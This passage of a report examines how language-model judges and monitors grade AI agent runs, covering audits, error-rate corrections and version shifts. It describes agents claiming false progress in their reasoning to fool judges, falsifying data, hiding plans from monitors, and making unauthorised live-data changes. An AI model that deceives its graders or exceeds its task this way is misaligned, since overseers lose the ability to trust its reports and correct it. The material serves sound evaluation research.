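When the final state isn't enough to grade the run, a judge could split the chain of thought into separate statements, look for an action or observation that bears on each, and ignore any that the record contradicts or doesn't support. In the rewritten Beppu booking, the click on the 31st contradicts the claim that the agent selected 30 March. The claim that the site confirmed the date needs a screenshot of the confirmation. A statement of intention, such as a plan to apply the breakfast filter next, has nothing to be checked against, and the judge doesn't need to believe it to grade the run.

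Khalifa and colleagues call for judges that compare the agent's claims with the evidence, but they didn't build one. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest among recent work on agents. It first uses a language model to condense the agent's reasoning. The model keeps the agent's descriptions of the screen and of its intended action, and discards its plans and diagnoses, which may contain errors. Another model with verification tools then checks the run and returns a verdict and a confidence level.

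Keeping the action descriptions should avoid much of the lost recall, because the judge can still see what each click was for. However, the condensed version also keeps the agent's description of the screen, which often includes invented progress. The verifier would still receive a false report that the site confirmed 30 March, and would have to disprove it with its tools.

*FormalJudge* (2026) checks each tool call instead of each claim. It uses three language models: one works with Dafny, a programming language for proving that code meets a specification, another assesses meaning, and the third combines their findings. This approach suits rules that can be stated exactly, such as a spending limit, better than requests like finding a convenient hotel. The study treats Claude Opus 4.5's labels as correct, so agreement with them doesn't rule out mistakes that language models share.

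Errors add up when a judge makes many small checks. Suppose a 21-step run contains two claims per step, all of them true, and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. It would reject at least one claim in about a third of such runs (1 − 0.99⁴² = 34%). A judge that failed a run for one rejected claim would lose a lot of recall, so it is safer to ignore that claim and decide on the remaining evidence.

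A judge can start with a shortened version of a long record to reduce how much it has to read. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) tests verifiers on trajectories with some of the low-level execution hidden. One of its verifiers first decides whether it needs the hidden details, then gives its verdict in a separate stage. This verifier is instructed to treat everything in the record as untrusted, including the agent's messages and the contents of web pages, and never to follow instructions found there. These instructions are broader than the warning in the web experiment, which covered only the agent's thoughts.

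### Verdicts that depend on the agent's intentions

A judge can't answer some questions from an agent's actions alone. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a set of sales records, and the agent deletes 40 rows. It may have mistaken them for duplicates, or it may have falsified the data by deleting rows that spoiled the trend the user was hoping for. The actions and the final state are the same in both cases, and the chain of thought may be the only evidence of what the agent thought it was asked to do.

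The judge should check the agent's interpretation of the request against the user's words and what the agent did next, because an agent could use a far-fetched interpretation to excuse almost anything. For example, an agent that believed the rows were duplicates would probably have compared them first.

An agent's reasoning can also show a plan that isn't visible in its actions. In Anthropic's test of agents with a harmful side task, the reviewing model caught Claude Opus 4.8 more often when it could read the agent's reasoning.

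A developer can use two judges rather than choose between showing one judge all of the agent's reasoning and showing it none. The first would decide whether the agent completed the task from the actions, the observations and the final state. The second would also read the reasoning and assess the agent's intentions, but could not change the first judge's verdict. This would roughly double the cost of judging, and the second judge could still be misled by false accounts in the reasoning. But an agent could no longer pass a failed task by describing it well in its reasoning.

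### Graders used in training

OpenAI distinguishes between judges whose verdicts are used as rewards and models that only monitor for misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for the safety evidence a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. The guidelines apply only to this stage of training.

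One reason to withhold an agent's chain of thought from the grader is that penalising the agent for what it writes there can teach it to hide its plans, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Withholding it also prevents the grader from rewarding false claims of progress in the reasoning, although the agent may still learn to make false claims in its final message.

OpenAI hasn't always kept to this practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders could see the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. This qualifies the credit METR gave the company for not training against the chain of thought. OpenAI investigated the consequences, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with its analysis.

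Monitors, by contrast, are supposed to read the reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that effective monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal mistakes or unsafe behaviour, and gives the example of a model stating in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat. A judge in an evaluation can read the reasoning for the same reason, as long as its verdicts don't feed back into training. A developer can easily break that condition by training several versions of an agent and keeping the one that such a judge scores highest. This also selects for reasoning that the judge scores highly, though much more weakly than reinforcement learning would.

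## Testing the judge and correcting its scores

An auditor can test a judge by changing one thing in the input and counting how many verdicts change. The test uses only the verdicts, so it works even when the judge's written reasoning leaves out what drove them. It also shows whether a new prompt or procedure has improved the judge or only made it stricter, and it provides the error rates developers need to correct an agent's score.

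### An audit in four steps

To audit the judge, people label a sample of the agent's runs as successes or failures without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives the judge's recall and false positive rate. The sample needs many successes and many failures. If it contains only 20 successes and the judge passes 18, the true recall could be from about 70% to 97%.

Next, the auditor runs the judge several times on identical input, with the settings it will have in real use. The share of verdicts that change is the noise level, which the label-swap studies didn't report.

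The auditor then makes paired runs that differ in one irrelevant feature, such as the name of the agent's model or the confidence of its wording. Suppose the judge grades 200 failed runs twice on identical input, and 6 verdicts change from fail to pass while 6 change from pass to fail. When the auditor makes the wording more confident, 26 change to a pass and 6 to a fail. That is a net gain of 20 passes, or 10 percentage points. If the wording had no effect, a split as uneven as 26 to 6 would occur in about one in 2,000 audits.

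A judge's verdict can be stable but wrong both times. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, therefore count a judge as robust on a pair only if both verdicts are correct. Applying this test requires knowing the correct verdicts, which is another reason to collect human labels first.

Finally, a second judge grades the same runs, and people review the runs where the judges disagree. They should also review a random sample of the rest, since both judges can make the same mistake.

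### Correcting the pass rate

Let *s* be the agent's true success rate, *R* the judge's recall and *F* its false positive rate. The judge passes a share *R* of the successful runs and a share *F* of the failed ones, so its overall pass rate is

*p* = *sR* + (1 − *s*)*F*.

The right-hand side equals *F* + *s*(*R* − *F*), and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*p* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

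Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time, and the judge has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 29%. The judge passes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.29 = 49.4% of the runs, which is about 9 points too high. The formula corrects this to (0.494 − 0.29) / (0.80 − 0.29) = 40%.

Wrongly passed failures raise an agent's score, and missed successes lower it. These errors cancel out when the agent's true success rate *s* equals *F* / (*F* + 1 − *R*), which is 59% for this judge. The judge would overrate agents that succeed less often than that and underrate those that succeed more often.

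### Why the error rates must come from the same agent

The formula gives the right answer only if *R* and *F* are right for the agent in question. The 29% in the example is GPT-4o's false positive rate on unaltered web runs, and in *Gaming the Judge* it rose to 56% when the reasoning contained invented progress. Suppose the agent learns to write like that but still succeeds 40% of the time. The judge now passes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.56 = 66% of its runs. A developer who corrects this with the old false positive rate gets

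(0.656 − 0.29) / (0.80 − 0.29) = 72%.

The corrected score is further from the true success rate than the raw score is. The new wording added 16 points to the pass rate, and dividing by *R* − *F*, which is 0.51, doubled them to 32. A second agent that reports its failures plainly and succeeds 50% of the time would get a corrected score of 50% and rank well below the first.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers to exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Mistral Large passed Qwen's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but the gap for Gemma 3 was only 9 points. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also had more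 trouble telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, with a gap of 18 points compared with 53 for Qwen. On maths questions, this judge's gaps for the two models were nearly equal (64 and 67 points), and sharing error rates would have been much safer.

Fiedler suggests checking whether *R* − *F* is large and similar across the models under comparison, but says that passing this check isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for all of them. The check can miss a serious problem. If an agent's wording raised both rates by 10 points, to 90% and 39%, the difference would still be 51 points, but correcting with the old rates would give 60% when the true figure is 40%. Comparing *R* and *F* separately is safer.

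### Whether the correction is worth the labels

Both the judge's pass rate and its error rates come from limited samples. The approximate 95% margin of error on the corrected score, before the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add, is

± 1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *s*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + *s*²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁ ] / (*R* − *F*),

where *n* is the number of runs the judge graded, *m*₀ the number of labelled failures and *m*₁ the number of labelled successes.

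Suppose people label 200 random runs of the agent from the example, and find 80 successes and 120 failures. The judge grades another 500. The table compares the correction with simply reporting the share of successes among the 200 labelled runs:

| | Plain wording (*F* = 29%) | Invented progress (*F* = 56%) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the corrected score | ±15 points | ±32 points |
| Margin of the labelled share alone | ±7 points | ±7 points |

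If people have to label 200 runs of every agent, the developer would do better to report the share calculated directly from those labels than to use the correction formula. The formula saves work only when one set of labels is used for many agents, which is safe only if the judge's error rates are similar across those agents.

Fiedler also tested a method that starts from the labelled share and uses the judge only to refine it:

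estimate = labelled share + *λ* × (*p*ₙ − *p*ₗ),

where *p*ₙ is the judge's pass rate on the new runs, *p*ₗ is its pass rate on the labelled ones, and *λ* is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the new runs happen to contain more successes than the labelled ones, the judge's pass rate should show it. In the example, this would narrow the margin from 6.8 to about 6.2 points with plain wording and to 6.6 with invented progress. A poor judge adds little, but it does little harm either. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable when two models had different error rates, while the shared correction could do worse than no correction at all.

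### Agreement and chance

Many benchmarks report only how often a judge agrees with people. Some of that agreement would occur if the judge guessed. Cohen's kappa removes it:

*κ* = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing.

In the invented example from the first section, the judge and the true labels agreed on 78 of 100 runs. The judge passed 54% of the runs and 40% had succeeded, so passing 54% at random would have matched the true labels about 0.54 × 0.40 + 0.46 × 0.60 = 49% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.57.

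*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine companies. The judges made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

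Chance explains only part of that drop. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one in three, because people could choose either answer or a tie. With that chance level, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the drop probably occurs because the agreement figure leaves out the comparisons people called a tie, while kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement, so roughly half of the drop probably comes from ties and half from chance. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average drop was only 10 points.

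The results also depend heavily on the benchmark. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 across the judges on MT-Bench, which mostly records people's preferences, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

### Repeatable verdicts and hidden weaknesses

Norman and colleagues also ran 16 of the judges several times on the same comparisons, presenting the two answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it had the strongest position bias. It picked the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Repeatability alone doesn't make a judge useful, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

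The researchers ran every judge at temperature zero, which makes a judge more likely to repeat its scores, so the high reliability is partly due to this setting. They also turned off or minimised the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't show how these judges behave when they reason at length. None of the benchmarks involved agents.

They report that the length of an answer hardly affected the verdicts. Their measure was the correlation between verdicts and differences in length, which was below 0.011 for every judge. That is weak evidence about padding, because good answers may be longer or shorter than bad ones for legitimate reasons. A paired test, which pads one answer and leaves everything else alone, is more informative. When Li and colleagues padded the worse answer in 245 difficult comparisons, the share that a judge got right both with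 and without the padding ranged from 11% for GPT-4o-mini to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The low figures partly reflect how they chose the comparisons, since at least one of the seven judges had got each of them wrong.)

Li and colleagues measured eight such conditions separately, including sensitivity to invented facts, faulty logic and missing qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on those difficult comparisons, at 90%, but caught only 59% of the answers that left out an important qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall but caught 71% of them.

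That gap disappeared on a second set, which the researchers built without reference to the judges' errors. Sonnet 4.5 was again the most accurate judge overall (76%) but again did badly on omissions (37%). Llama-3.3-70B was less accurate overall (68%) but reached 57% on omissions. Only 30 comparisons tested omissions, so the order of the judges is uncertain. Still, a developer whose agents tend to leave failed steps out of their summaries should test the judge on omissions rather than rely on its average accuracy.

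### When a new version replaces the judge

An audit applies only to the judge version it tested. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave old and new versions of three open-weight judges the same instructions and 348 machine-learning research proposals.

When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1 as the judge, it gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Its rationales were still specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked only for a list of defects, it distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones better than 3.1 had. An auditor who read the rationales would have concluded that the judge understood the material, even though its scores had become nearly worthless.

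From repeated runs, the researchers estimate that the replacement accounts for only 14 points of the 59% turnover in the top group. The old version was already erratic, and the estimate implies that about 45% of the group would have changed if that version had graded twice.

Of the other two replacements, the new Qwen version was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so newer judges are not always stricter. The new Gemma version was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. Adding a constant to every score can largely correct a uniform shift like Qwen's average change, but no single adjustment corrects a change like Gemma's, because proposals with the same old score get different new scores.

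Zhang and Yang propose running a test of about 200 calls before using a new judge. It checks whether the judge still uses its scale, then whether its ranking of items differs by more than the noise level, and finally whether its average has moved. They set the thresholds after seeing some of the data. They later applied the test to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where it correctly detected a shift towards strictness but understated it. The two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the 48 test proposals but 33% of the larger pool.

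A more capable model may not be a better judge for a given task. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax models on four datasets. Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next brought a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

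### Choosing the second judge

A second judge is more useful the more its mistakes differ from the first's. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a model's errors correlated when it voted several times. On a scale where 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together, Qwen3 models scored 0.94 to 0.97 and MiniMax models 0.66 to 0.71. Extra votes from the same model therefore added almost nothing. Combining different models helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

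For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research took real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each one, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. Sixteen models then rated the severity of the failures in 2,904 trajectories on a scale from 1 to 10.

The judges weighed the same facts differently. In one trajectory, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, because the fix had worked and the system was internal. In another trajectory, an agent committed a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. If a developer sends every run scored 7 or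 higher to a human reviewer, the reviewer's workload would be very different under these two judges.

Averaging the scores of different models worked better than averaging repeated scores from one model. Models from the same company often made similar errors, with correlations as high as 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The best combinations all included models from different companies, but they improved the ranking only slightly. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, and adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo chose these three models using the same data it used to measure the gain, so the gain may be overstated.

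The reference scores also came from language models, but these scored in several stages and were told which failure had been inserted. Apollo Research adjusted the process until its own reviewers agreed with 99 of 100 scores. A judge could still score well by sharing the reference models' biases. Scores from Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other (0.93) more than any judge's scores agreed with the reference, so agreement between two judges can't replace human labels.

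Apollo found almost no relationship between the length of a judge's rationale and the quality of its scores, so a detailed explanation is no reason to trust a verdict more.

### Using a judge to check reasoning

An auditor might also want a model to decide whether an agent's or a judge's chain of thought is faithful. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested three models on a similar task. They took 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. In one version they replaced a step with one that didn't follow, and in others they deleted steps.

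The judges were fairly good at assessing a single step when given the steps before it. o4-mini identified 92% of the faulty steps and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 identified 95% of the faulty steps but wrongly rejected 30% of the sound ones.

They did much worse when they had to find the fault in a whole solution:

| Judge | Altered solutions in which it reported an error | Altered solutions in which it named the right step | Intact solutions in which it reported an error |
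|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88% | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 68% | 40% |

The last column shows the most serious problem for an auditor. If one solution in ten contained an error, o4-mini would flag 94% of the faulty solutions and 40% of the correct ones, so about four in five of its flags would be false alarms. Asking the judges for the faulty step may have encouraged them to find one, although they could answer that there was none.

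The judges also overrated incomplete reasoning. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4, compared with a reference score of 2.2. The reference scores aren't an independent standard, because they came from GPT-4.1, which was shown the deleted steps. Still, the judges' scores fell surprisingly little for so much missing text.

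These tests measure whether written reasoning is valid and complete, not whether it is faithful. A model can write a valid, complete proof after choosing its answer for another reason, and even a judge with a perfect score on C²-Faith couldn't detect that from the text. In the hint tests, detectors disagreed widely even though they knew which cue to look for. A model that reads a judge's rationale without knowing what might be missing has a harder task, and the results on deleted steps suggest that it would often accept the rationale as complete.
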